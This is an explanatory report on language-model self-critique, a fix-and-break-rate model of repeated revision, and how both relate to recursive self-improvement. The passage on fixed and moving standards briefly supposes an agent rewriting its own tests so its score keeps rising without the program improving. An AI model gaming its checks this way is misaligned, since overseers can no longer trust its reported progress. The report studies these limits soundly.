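# Self-Critique in Language Models and Recursive Self-Improvement

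## The self-critique loop, recursive self-improvement and the claim that links them

In self-critique, a language model drafts an answer, criticizes the draft, and then writes a revised answer. Anyone with access to a model can try it. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves itself or its successor, and each improvement helps to make the next. It began as speculation in the middle of the twentieth century, and by 2026 several AI companies were working towards it. Some researchers regard self-critique as an early step towards recursive self-improvement. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what improves when a model corrects itself.

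### What happens when a model revises an answer

A language model takes in text and produces a continuation, one short piece at a time. Its output depends on its weights, the numbers inside the model that make some continuations likelier than others, and on its context, the text it is working from. This includes the instructions, the question and whatever the model has already written in the session. Developers set the weights during training by running the model over enormous amounts of text, and later over scored attempts at tasks, and adjusting the numbers slightly each time to make better outputs more likely. Inference time is the period after training, when people use the model, and ordinary use does not change the weights. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) classify methods of improvement by whether they change the weights. Optimisation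 turns data into abilities stored in the weights, while refinement at inference time improves the output without changing the model.

Suppose someone asks a model for the average speed of a van that drives 60 kilometres to a town at 30 kilometres per hour and returns by the same road at 60. The model's draft gives 45, halfway between the two speeds. Prompted to look for mistakes in the draft, the model writes that the van spends two hours on the way out and one on the way back, so the slower speed should count for more. Prompted again for a new answer that takes account of this criticism, it divides 120 kilometres by three hours and gets 40. Current models get this question right at the first attempt, but the pattern is the same on problems they find hard. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) traces this loop of drafting, criticism and revision to two systems from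 2023, Self-Refine and Reflexion.

The criticism works by entering the context. The model has the same weights when it writes 40 as when it wrote 45, but it is continuing a different text. A revision can therefore also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. A model that has correctly drafted 40 may, when asked to find mistakes, invent one and change its answer to 45. The loop cannot establish which revision was right without an outside signal, meaning information about correctness that the model did not produce itself, such as the result of a small simulation of the van. If the user asks the original question again in a new session, the model is just as likely to answer 45 as it was before.

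### Four places where an improvement can land

In the van example the improvement landed in the answer. The user keeps the corrected number, and the model keeps nothing.

The lesson could instead be stored in the harness, the set of prompts, tools, memory and control code that surrounds a model and lets it carry out tasks as an agent. An agent might write "weight average speeds by time" in a notes file that the harness loads at the start of each later session. The lesson then lasts as long as the file does, and anyone can read or delete it. *Recursive Self-Improvement* places the start of real self-improvement here, because an agent that records a skill or adds a tool changes the system that handles future tasks, while one that only edits some code and reruns a test does not.

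Developers can also train the model on the corrected solution to put the improvement into its weights. If the training works, the model gives the better answer on its first attempt, without a note or criticism in its context, and continues to do so until further training changes that. Test-time training is an intermediate case, in which a system adjusts its weights during use for a single query or session.

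The last place where improvement can happen is the process that builds the next model, which includes the training code, the methods for selecting data and the choice of which experiments to run. A gain here improves the successor, and potentially every later model that the same process produces, but not the present model. Chen and colleagues therefore describe this kind of improvement as compounding across systems.

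Improvements can move between these places. Weng (2026) allows that many harness improvements may eventually move into the core model, though someone will still have to specify goals and context. Durable changes can also do harm. A bad revision is lost with the answer, but Chen and colleagues point out that a corrupted skill in a shared library can spread to other agents.

### From Good's argument to a company goal

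The idea of machines improving machines is much older than language models. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) begins its account in 1965 with Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasoned, such a machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that left human intelligence far behind.

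The middle step of Good's argument is hard to dispute, but the argument starts from a machine already far more capable than humans, so it doesn't explain how to build one. (In a 1959 report, Good had required only a machine good enough to work on designing a better one.) The argument also doesn't specify how large the improvements would be. Each machine could design a slightly better one without causing an intelligence explosion.

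Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, tried to describe the earlier part of the path. Yudkowsky's "seed AI" is an AI designed to understand, modify and recursively improve itself. It begins weak, with human programmers doing most of the work, and takes over more of its own development as it becomes able to. The most useful part of the account today is the distinction between weakly and strongly self-improving processes. In a weakly self-improving process, an improver of roughly constant ability works on a growing body of material. Yudkowsky's example is human culture, where knowledge makes it easier to acquire more knowledge but people's brains stay much the same. In a strongly self-improving process, the improvements increase the improver's own ability.

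By that standard, a self-critique loop is at best weakly self-improving, because it revises a draft while the model's weights stay fixed. A long chain of revisions might still produce something impressive, as human culture has. But the process would be strongly self-improving only if the gains also improved the model doing the revising. Yudkowsky was also less optimistic about recursion than the term's later reputation suggests, and warned that it is a consequence of having a seed AI and "not a cheap way to achieve AI".

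By the mid-2010s, the literature on recursive self-improvement was large enough to survey. Yampolskiy (2015) reviewed types of self-improving software and their computational limits in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*. In 2026 the phrase became a business term. Efrati reports in *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’* that Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, called recursive self-improvement a "key part of the investment thesis" behind the industry's spending.

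AI companies use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the phrase for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, which it describes as a possible future stage. Yet Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, has described recursive self-improvement "in the broadest sense" as already happening, as quoted in Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) treats it as a matter of degree. OpenAI reports progress towards it, counts an "automated research intern" as a milestone already reached, and reserves "full RSI" for an end state that it does not yet know how to reach safely. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities. According to The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to August 8, 2026* (2026), the start-up Poetiq applies the phrase to a system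 that upgrades its own harnesses, prompts and code but not the underlying model's weights.

So an announcement that recursive self-improvement has begun may be true in Poetiq's sense but false in Anthropic's stricter one. Salvaggio asks what the "self" in the phrase refers to. It could be a model, a model with its harness, or a company full of people using models. The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* separates an "easy" version, in which an AI builds a successor, from a "hard" one, in which it modifies itself, and its author suspects that the hard version may be impossible for neural networks. The definition at the start of this section covers both versions. It requires each improvement to help make the next, which excludes a model that corrects one answer but retains nothing from the correction.

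### Fixed standards and moving ones

Judging whether something has improved requires a way to tell better from worse. Chen and colleagues call this the evaluator, a term that covers proof checkers, test suites, human raters, and other models acting as judges. Their main distinction is between bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator, and open-ended recursive self-improvement, which changes both the system and the criteria or machinery of improvement, with no fixed external reference.

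An agent repairing a program to pass tests written by someone else is doing bounded work. Its progress is easy to measure, and the work ends when the tests pass. If the agent can also rewrite the tests, the work can continue indefinitely, but a rising score no longer shows that the program is improving. Chen and colleagues sorted 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that nearly all of them described bounded work. Their sample contains only public papers, though, and they acknowledge that work inside the leading companies is visible only when the companies choose to publish it.

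This distinction between bounded and open-ended processes does not correspond neatly to recursion. If an AI system designs a successor, which designs another, and every generation is scored on the same fixed benchmark, the process is recursive under Anthropic's definition but bounded under the survey's. A system that rewrites its own grading criteria every week is open-ended, though it might be getting steadily worse. *Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a position in between, where the standard rises each round but stays independent of the agent.

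Plain self-critique is also an awkward case. Chen and colleagues class the refinement of outputs as the purest form of bounded improvement, but when a model has only its own opinion of its draft to go on, the evaluator is fixed without being external. Improvement is then limited by a fixed standard, without the assurance an external one would give.

### The linking claim and its two routes

The case for a link starts from the fact that flaws are often easier to recognise than to avoid. Checking a factorisation by multiplying two numbers, for example, takes far less work than finding the factors. If language models have the same advantage, their revised answers will on average be better than their drafts, without new human input. Recursive self-improvement would then require keeping that gain and building on it. Charlie Snell and co-workers, whom Chen and colleagues quote, found that computation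 spent on revision and search at inference time can improve results more than the same computation spent on a larger model. They called this way of allocating computation "a critical step towards building generally self-improving agents".

Training is one way to keep the difference. Developers collect the revised answers, discard the ones that look bad, and train the model to produce the rest at the first attempt. In the van example, the training data would pair the original question with the solution that ends in 40. The new model would then write drafts as good as the old model's revisions, and could criticise and revise those drafts in turn. Yang and colleagues include this reuse in their definition of self-improvement, in which outputs from earlier stages provide stronger training signals for later ones.

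The other route points the critic at the code and plans used to build models. "AI is code, and AI can code," as the entrepreneur Richard Socher put it in Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026). A model that can find a mistake in a sum can perhaps find one in a training program, a harness or a plan for an experiment, and fixing that mistake improves the process that produces the next model. Parts of this route already exist. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that revises programs and scores them automatically, has found improvements to Google's AI infrastructure. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer built on the company's model Claude reads code changes before they are merged, and a retrospective analysis suggested that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. That is useful but some distance from recursion, because the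 bugs were in a product, and catching them saves engineers' time without in itself making the next Claude more capable.

The strongest version of the claim combines the two routes. Training on revised answers makes a model a better critic of code and research, the better critic improves the training process, and the improved process produces a still better model. This would be Good's loop built from existing components, and it could start without an ultraintelligent machine.

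Both routes rely on the critic being right. For training, it may be enough that criticism helps more often than it hurts, since developers can average over many thousands of answers. Research needs a more reliable critic, because a wrong judgement about which experiment to run can waste weeks of computation before anyone notices. Der Spiegel (2026) reports the worry that an AI unable to tell whether its own inventions are any good may halt after the first loop.

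### Four tests of the claim

One can test whether a gain lasts by starting a new session without the earlier criticism and checking whether the system does better than it did before. A self-critique loop alone always fails this test because its criticism stays within the session. It can pass only if another mechanism updates the harness, the weights or the process that builds the next model.

A model trained on the van question might have learned only that the answer is 40, which wouldn't help it with new problems. One way to check is to ask about a driver who buys 60 dollars' worth of fuel at 2 dollars a litre and another 60 dollars' worth at 3. The average price per litre is 2.40, but a model that has only memorised the van answer will probably say 2.50. For recursive self-improvement, what the model learns has to transfer much further, from the problems in the training data to the work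 of building AI systems.

*Does it make the next round of improvement better?* This test separates recursive self-improvement from ordinary improvement, and a system can pass the previous two and fail it. For example, a model may get better at answering questions without getting better at criticising answers. Yudkowsky noted that one self-made improvement may enable a second without the second enabling a third. Suppose that the first round yields a gain of size *g* and that each later round yields *r* times the gain of the round before. If *r* is less than 1, the total gain over endless rounds approaches *g*/(1 − *r*), so if *r* is one half, the total approaches twice the first gain. If *r* equals 1, every round yields the same gain, and if *r* is greater than 1, the gains grow. Yudkowsky's later *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* restates Good's argument in similar terms, as a question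 about the growth rate of "cognitive reinvestment". Evidence from a single round can establish *g* but not *r*, however large the gain.

A self-critique loop can keep improving its output only if it keeps finding new signal. A set of a hundred tests provides no further signal once a program passes them all. Similarly, a critic with the same weights as the author may share the misconceptions that caused the mistakes, and once it has dealt with the errors it can detect, further rounds can only rearrange the text. Yudkowsky described the most primitive self-improving systems in similar terms, as having a limited set of routines that run out of visible opportunities, whereas more advanced systems make improvements that reveal further possible improvements. New signal might come from experiments, harder problems, or a judge that improves along with the system. Each of these requires extra work,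 and with the judge it is again hard to know whether its own changes are improvements.

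## A mathematical model of repeated revision and why it levels off

A round of revision makes some wrong answers right and some right answers wrong. A mathematical model that tracks only these two changes predicts that accuracy will rise most in the early rounds of a self-critique loop and then level off. It also predicts when another round will lower accuracy.

### The formula and its limit

Let *p* be the share of a set of questions that a language model has answered correctly. The fix rate, *f*, is the share of wrong answers that one round of revision makes right, and the break rate, *b*, is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. After the round, the correct answers are the right ones that survived plus the wrong ones that the model fixed:

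next accuracy = *p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

Suppose *f* is 0.20, *b* is 0.05, and the model starts with 60 of 100 answers right. The first round fixes 8 of the 40 wrong answers and breaks 3 of the 60 right ones, which leaves 65 right. The second round raises accuracy to 68.75% and the third to about 71.6%. The gains shrink because each round has fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to break.

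Accuracy stops moving when the two flows cancel, which happens when (1 − *p*)*f* equals *pb*. Solving for *p* gives the limit:

limit = *f*/(*f* + *b*)

In the example this is 0.20/0.25, or 80%. Subtracting the limit from both sides of the first formula shows how quickly accuracy gets there:

next accuracy − limit = (1 − *f* − *b*)(*p* − limit)

Each round multiplies the distance to the limit by 1 − *f* − *b*, which here is 0.75. The distance falls from 20 points to 15, then to 11.25 and about 8.4. At the limit of 80% accuracy, individual answers keep changing, but the score stays the same because each round fixes 4 of the 20 wrong answers and breaks 4 of the 80 right ones.

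The gains shrink by the same factor as the distance, so the ratio *r* between successive gains is 0.75. The first gain *g* is 5 points, so the earlier formula for the total gain, *g*/(1 − *r*), gives 20 points. Neither rate can be negative, so *r* cannot be greater than 1. Revision at constant rates therefore cannot produce the growing gains that Good's intelligence explosion would need.

### Why stronger models need a lower break rate

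A round raises accuracy only if (1 − *p*)*f* is greater than *pb*, that is, only if accuracy is below the limit. With the rates from the example, a model that starts at 90% gets worse. Out of every 100 answers, the round fixes 2 of the 10 wrong ones and breaks 4.5 of the 90 right ones, so accuracy drops to 87.5%. Further rounds lower it towards 80%.

In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) writes the break-even condition in terms of the fix rate, which must exceed the break rate multiplied by *p*/(1 − *p*). That multiplier rises steeply as accuracy, *p*, approaches 100%. The last column shows the highest break rate at which revision does not lower accuracy if the fix rate is 0.20.

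| Accuracy before the round | *p*/(1 − *p*) | Break-even *b* when *f* = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 13.3% |
| 75% | 3 | 6.7% |
| 90% | 9 | 2.2% |
| 95% | 19 | 1.1% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.2% |

At 95% accuracy, a model that breaks more than 1 in 19 of its correct answers loses accuracy overall, even if it fixes every wrong one. Reitich applies the same calculation to a published result for GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, on 200 school maths problems. GPT-4 had 191 right before correcting itself, so it could gain at most 9 and lose up to 191. Afterwards it had 183 right. These totals don't show how many answers it fixed and how many it broke. It may have broken 8 and fixed none, or broken 17 and fixed all 9 that were wrong.

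The fix rate may also fall as models improve. *Mind the Gap* (2024) notes that a model with 99% accuracy has at most one percentage point left to gain, and that its remaining errors are likely to be subtle. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes an "Error Depth Hypothesis", which holds that stronger models make deeper errors that resist self-correction, while weaker models make shallow, easily fixed ones. If the fix rate at 90% accuracy were 0.10 instead of 0.20, the tolerable break rate would halve to 1.1%. A stronger model may also be a better critic and break fewer answers. The formula gives the highest break rate such a model can tolerate, but its actual break rate has to be measured.

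### Deriving and testing the model question by question

The formula assumes that the fix and break rates stay the same from one round to the next. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) justifies this for one question at a time. In its procedure, the language model sees its latest answer but none of the earlier ones, so its chance of fixing or breaking that answer doesn't depend on how many rounds have passed, at least if we treat all wrong answers to a question alike. Each question has its own fix rate, break rate and limit.

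Extending this to a whole dataset also assumes that the average fix and break rates stay constant, but they can change between rounds as the sets of right and wrong answers change. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 questions fall into two equal groups and the model starts at 60% on both. In one group, each round of revision fixes 40% of the wrong answers and breaks nothing. In the other, it fixes nothing and breaks 10% of the right answers. The average rates at the start are 0.20 and 0.05, as before, and the first round again gives 65%. The next two rounds give only 67.1% and 67.55%, and then accuracy starts to fall. It ends at 50%, with the first group entirely right and the second entirely wrong, whereas constant average rates would have led to 80%.

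Yang and colleagues measured the averages over several rounds for Llama3-8B, a small open model from Meta, and found them nearly constant. They then tested the formula on up to eight language models and eight datasets covering maths, programming and general knowledge, though they did not run every combination. They estimated the starting accuracy and the two rates from a single round of revision, and used these to predict accuracy over five rounds. Observed accuracy stayed close to the predicted curve and approached the limit without passing it.

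Many theories would predict a curve that rises and flattens, so the good fit is only moderate evidence. A more demanding test used planted right and wrong first answers to start Llama3-8B at accuracies of 0%, 20% and so on up to 100%. The model finished at the same accuracy from every starting point, as the formula requires, so revision helped the runs that began with bad answers and hurt those that began with perfect ones.

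Yang and colleagues also changed the rates deliberately. They added an oracle, a checker with access to the correct answers, which ended revision as soon as the model got a question right. This set the break rate to zero, and accuracy climbed towards 100%. (With *b* at zero and *f* at 0.20, ten rounds would take a model from 60% to about 95.7%.) When they instead added "Are you sure?" to the prompt, Llama3-8B abandoned correct answers to school maths problems. Its limit fell below its starting accuracy, and each round lowered its accuracy further.

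Yang and colleagues conclude that their theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction", meaning self-critique without an outside signal. This conclusion goes further than the evidence. The limit depends on the ratio of the two rates, so a model that fixed 20% of its errors while breaking only 0.2% of its right answers would level off at 99% accuracy. Five of the eight language models had fewer than 10 billion weights, which is small by current standards. The prompt only asked the question again, without requesting criticism, so a prompt that produced a useful critique might have had a higher limit. Yang and colleagues themselves suggest trying several prompts and keeping the one with the highest limit.

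### What the rates belong to

Reitich's experiments suggest that the rates *f* and *b* depend on the combination of task, prompt, supplied information and model, not on the model alone.

In the main experiment, two small open models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, solved the same 500 arithmetic problems. Each then solved them again with the other's worked solution in its context. Llama fixed 32 of its 81 wrong answers but broke 114 of its 419 right ones, so its accuracy fell from 0.838 to 0.674. Mistral fixed 263 of its 327 wrong answers and broke 10 of its 173 right ones, which raised its accuracy from 0.346 to 0.852.

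This experiment shows that swapping the models' roles can be enough to change the sign of the net effect. The break rate was 27% in one direction and 6% in the other. Mistral's large gain only brought it about level with Llama working alone, so the pair did hardly better than the stronger model. The experiment did not test self-critique, because the solutions came from another model and the prompt did not ask for criticism.

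A second experiment used the same reviser throughout and varied its context. Llama 3.2 revised 357 of its own Python programs that already passed their tests. When the context contained only the task and the program, it broke 28 of them, or 7.8%. When the context also included material that Mistral had written for the same task, it broke 100. Even if revision repaired every failing program, a break rate of 7.8% would mean that the limit could be no higher than about 93%.

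The predictions are also less accurate when the mix of tasks changes. Reitich estimated rates on arithmetic problems with one to five levels of nested operations. When new problems had the same mix of levels, a single average pair of rates predicted accuracy with an average error of 0.8 points. When the target set contained problems of only one level, the error grew to 7.1 points, and using separate rates for each level cut it to about 3.8. A company that measured its rates on a benchmark and applied them to its customers' questions would face the same problem, and those questions probably wouldn't be labeled by difficulty.

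Reitich notes that Aofan Liu and Jingxiang Meng independently derived the same break-even condition in 2026, and tested commercial models as well as open ones. Their agreement is unsurprising, since the condition is arithmetic. The experiments can only show whether the rates stay stable enough to be used for prediction.

### What would lift the ceiling

The limit changes only if the fix rate or the break rate changes. With the fix rate at 0.20, halving the break rate from 0.05 to 0.025 raises the limit from 80% to 88.9%, and halving it again raises the limit to 94.1%. If every round halved the break rate, accuracy would approach 100%. Such a loop could arguably be called recursive, because each round would make the next one better at revising.

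A plain self-critique loop has no obvious way to do this, since the weights stay fixed and the model sees only its last answer. If the model could see the whole history of drafts and criticisms, it might stop returning to answers it had rejected for good reason, or it might repeat a bad argument from an early round. Either way, the rates could then change from round to round, and the simple formula would no longer apply. Training the model on its revised answers could change the rates more durably.

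Even with only the last answer carried forward, labeling answers as right or wrong may be too coarse, because two wrong answers can differ in how close they are to being right. Reitich examined a related question by running two different operations in sequence and comparing the result with a prediction that combined their separately measured rates. The prediction was fairly close on average, but for one group of problems a predicted probability was off by 13 percentage points. The gap could mean that an answer's history matters beyond whether it was right, but the group contained only 100 problems, so it could also be chance.

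New information can improve both rates at once. If a test suite reports which programs fail, the model can leave the passing ones alone, which lowers the break rate. An error message that points to the faulty line can raise the fix rate.

### Whether a model can learn from its own output

A more general objection to self-critique is that everything in the critique came from the model in the first place, so the model cannot learn anything from it. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, connect this intuition to the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Let *X* be some fact, *Y* everything the model has to go on (its weights and the prompt), and *Z* the text it writes. If *Z* depends on *X* only through *Y*, then

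*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*)

Here *I* is mutual information, Claude Shannon's measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin in a locked room. If a model receives no report of the result, its chance of naming the right side stays at one half, however many times it drafts, criticises and revises its answer. No prompt can change this, so the objection is correct in this sense. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) similarly says that inference can unpack what a system already represents without acquiring a new empirical fact.

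But unpacking the information someone already has can take most of the effort. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discusses an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Many people can confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591, perhaps by working out 40² − 3². The same people would probably struggle to find the prime factors of 1591, although the two answers have the same content. In Shannon's terms, anyone who has the number 1591 has no uncertainty left about its factors, because the number determines them. The inequality therefore doesn't prevent anyone from finding the factors by calculation.

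For large numbers, finding factors is far harder than checking them. In 1991, RSA Security published a list of numbers, each the product of two secret primes, as a challenge. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reports that in September 2026 an engineer, Eric Lu, posted a 130-digit factor of RSA-260, a 260-digit number on the list. A colleague said the search may have taken at least seven months. Checking the result takes one division. For 35 years, anyone with the list had complete information, in Shannon's sense, about the factors of RSA-260.

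The record lasted 16 days. Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that an Anthropic researcher then used Claude and idle graphics chips to factor the larger RSA-896. Ivezic adds that numbers of 2,048 bits, the size of many current encryption keys, are still out of reach for conventional computers. Nobody has proved that factoring must be hard, and better methods may yet narrow the gap between 896 and 2,048 bits.

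*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general version of this reply. Shannon's measure assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, who gains no information by processing data, but processing can create usable information for an observer with limited computing power. One of the paper's examples is Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, which was given the rules of chess but no human games and became superhuman by playing against itself. AlphaZero is weaker support for self-critique than it may appear, because the rules determined who had won each game, so the system always had a reliable result to learn from.

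Extra computation doesn't always produce something worth learning, either. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the output of three cellular automata, which are simple rules for repeatedly updating a row of cells. The three programs were very similar and used the same amount of computation. One produced regular patterns that the models learned almost immediately, and another produced output that they never learned to predict. Only the third produced structure that they kept learning as training continued.

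Huang and colleagues describe self-improvement in language models as "a computational phenomenon rather than a statistical one". A model can easily calculate the probability it assigns to a finished answer, but finding the most probable of all possible answers can be extremely hard. The researchers had seven language models each produce 50 answers to every question, and kept the answer to which the model assigned the highest probability. Across six tasks, this often worked better than the usual shortcut of choosing the most likely piece of text at each step. The gain came from computation alone, with no outside signal, but it depended on more probable answers being correct more often and on a good answer appearing among the 50.

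In the two-rate model, an easy check lowers the break rate, *b*. Suppose a language model multiplies its proposed factors and changes its answer only when the product is wrong. If its multiplication is reliable, it never breaks a correct factorisation, so *b* is zero and accuracy approaches 100% for any number the model has some chance of factoring. The model has no comparable check for the date of an obscure treaty, because it can consult only the memory that produced its draft. Even a perfect check doesn't speed up the search for a correct answer. If each round fixes one wrong answer in a million, halving the number of errors takes about 693,000 rounds.

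## Experiments on self-critique without outside feedback

Only experiments can show how often a model corrects its wrong answers and how often it changes right answers to wrong ones. The early experiments used models that are now out of date, and some of the gains they reported had causes other than self-critique. Experiments from 2026 found much larger gains on some tasks, but most lacked the comparisons needed to explain them.

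### Self-Refine and a missing instruction

Aman Madaan and colleagues published Self-Refine, one of the earliest self-critique loops, in 2023. In one test, the model had to write a coherent passage using all of 20 to 30 given concepts. First drafts covered 44% of the concepts, and revised drafts covered 67%.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) noticed that the prompt for the draft did not clearly ask for every concept, while the feedback prompt told the model to look for missing ones. With the original prompts, seven calls to a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 raised coverage from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they asked for all of the concepts at the start, a single call reached 81.8%, and revising that draft lowered coverage to 75.1%. This suggests that the extra calls on this task had mostly made up for an unclear prompt.

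Huang and colleagues accepted that self-critique could help with style or safety, where a model can judge its own output fairly well, but they doubted that models could judge their own reasoning.

### GPT-4's broken answers

In a test of reasoning, models answered a question, reviewed their answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. On 200 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, GPT-4 began with 191 right answers. It had 183 after one round and 178 after two. By the reasoning in the previous section, the first drop means that GPT-4 changed between 8 and 17 right answers to wrong ones in that round.

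In a second run, an oracle stopped GPT-4 from revising answers that were already right. Its score then rose to 195, so it fixed 4 of its 9 wrong answers over two rounds. If it also fixed at most 4 in the first round without the oracle, it changed 8 to 12 of its right answers (about 4% to 6%) to wrong ones in that round. This estimate is rough because GPT-4 answered with some randomness, so the two runs could have differed.

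Oracle results on multiple-choice questions can overstate how well a model corrects itself. GPT-3.5 scored 75.8% on CommonsenseQA, which offers five options per question, and 89.7% after two rounds with the oracle. But because the oracle rejects wrong options, guessing at random among the remaining ones would fix half of the wrong answers in two rounds and raise the score to 87.9%.

Without the oracle, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the same questions fell to 38.1% after one round. Much of the drop came from the wording of the prompt, which was an instruction to find problems with the answer. In *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) instead asked GPT-3.5 to check whether its answer was the most appropriate one, and set its temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero. Accuracy rose from 75.92% to 76.49% at best,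 a gain of 7 questions out of 1,221.

That shows the collapse was avoidable, but it is not an impressive ability. Huang and colleagues had seen something similar with GPT-4 Turbo. After their mildest prompt, which only asked the model to verify its answer and explain, it solved one fewer maths problem out of 200.

### Resampling, extra reasoning and unreadable answers

In a 2024 survey, Ryo Kamoi and colleagues argued that unfair comparisons had often made self-correction look better than it was. Revising an answer takes more computation than answering once, so a fair test compares self-correction with another method that uses the same amount of computation. The usual baseline is resampling, in which the model answers the question several times independently and the most common answer is taken as final.

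Huang and colleagues compared debate, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 criticised one another's answers, with a majority vote over separately sampled answers. On GSM8K, two rounds of debate used nine responses per question and scored 83.0%, up from 76.7% for a single answer. A majority vote over nine responses scored 88.2%. The gain from debate probably came just from pooling several attempts, which the vote did better.

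Newer models may benefit more from building on their own earlier work. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) tested Qwen3-30B, an open model, on difficult science questions with budgets of 2,000 to 16,000 tokens (short pieces of text). Repeated refinement beat a vote over separate attempts by 6.6 to 8.9 percentage points at every budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that newer models gained less than older ones from splitting a budget among separate attempts on all five of its benchmarks. This is weaker evidence for self-critique, because a single long attempt need not contain any. The study also counted a group of attempts as successful if any one was right, but in practice something would have to pick out the right one.

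The two approaches can also be combined. The method in *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) samples many solutions, has the model criticise and repair each one, and then takes a vote. It is still unclear which approach to choose for a given kind of task, and *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) criticises earlier comparisons for not giving practitioners this guidance.

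A critique also lets the model reason at greater length, which may help whether or not the critique finds a mistake. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 answered without explaining its reasoning and scored 75.35%. A critique that gave reasons before a verdict raised this to 75.92%. GPT-3.5 also scored 75.92% without any revision when the first prompt asked it to explain its reasoning.

Sometimes revision raises a model's score only because the scoring program can read the new answer. Benchmarks commonly use a program to find the final answer in a model's text, and it marks the question wrong if it finds none. A model that runs out of space before stating its answer gets another chance to state it when asked to revise. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, separated this effect from real changes of answer. When Qwen3.5-9B revised its answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice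 exam, its score rose by 14.5 points, but only 0.8 of those points came from questions on which the program could read both the first and revised answers. The program couldn't read about a fifth of the first answers.

An unreadable first answer might also have been wrong, in which case the revision corrected a real error. To check, Chen and colleagues took the model's existing reasoning from before and after revision and forced it to end with an option letter. The apparent gain fell from 14.5 points to 5.3. Format repair therefore explains most of the gain, and they leave open whether the rest is genuine correction or an effect of forcing an answer.

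The same problem can make revision look harmful. With prompts that often led to cut-off answers, revision seemed to lower the smaller Qwen3.5-2B's MMLU score by 5.3 points. With repaired prompts, it seemed to raise the score by 8.0. Among pairs of readable answers, the score rose 0.4 points with the original prompts and fell 2.3 with the repaired ones.

Chen and colleagues also tested two much larger models, though limits on free access left some data incomplete. In all five combinations of model and task, accuracy on readable answers showed no net change, even though apparent gains reached 27.5 points. They found a small real gain for models with 4 and 9 billion weights on TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions. A second look seems to help a little there, even though the model has nothing to check its memory against.

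### Large gains on checkable problems

The largest gains in recent work came on satisfiability problems, where checking a solution is much easier than finding one. Each problem is a list of conditions such as "A is true or B is false", and the task is to find values for the variables that meet all of them. This can be very hard, but anyone can check a proposed solution by going down the list.

Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested models mostly from late 2025 and early 2026 on satisfiability and five other benchmarks. One round of revision raised accuracy on satisfiability from 34.6% to 65.0% for Mistral Large, from 75.6% to 93.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 97% to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro. The models rarely replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Mistral Large did so for about 6% of its right answers, while correcting about half of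 its wrong ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did.

Results on other benchmarks were much less striking. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, Mistral Large and Claude Haiku 4.5 each lost about a point or less, while DeepSeek V3.1 gained nearly four. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 11.0% to 13.5%. Only 2.5 percentage points of the final score came from questions it had originally answered correctly, and the other 11 came from questions it had originally got wrong. Changing so many answers looks more like guessing again than correcting errors.

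Stav and colleagues also had two language models rate how easy it was to check an answer to each BBEH task. Revision tended to help more on tasks rated easier to check, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the ratings and the average gain. This supports their explanation, although the ratings came from models, and tasks that are easy to check may differ in other ways.

Self-critique can make answers worse when there is no clear standard to check them against. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to give a one-word clue that pointed to several target words. On review, it replaced its clue about 99% of the time, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Most of the other models improved slightly.

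The study had no resampling baseline, so it can't show that criticism was a better use of computation than a vote over fresh attempts. On satisfiability, Mistral Large kept 94% of its right answers. This is evidence against the possibility that it simply started again with a one-in-three chance of success, because it would then probably have lost many of them. Format repair could produce the same low break rate, though, because it fixes unreadable answers and leaves readable ones unchanged. Applying Chen and colleagues' method to these answers would help to settle the matter.

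### People and models under the same conditions

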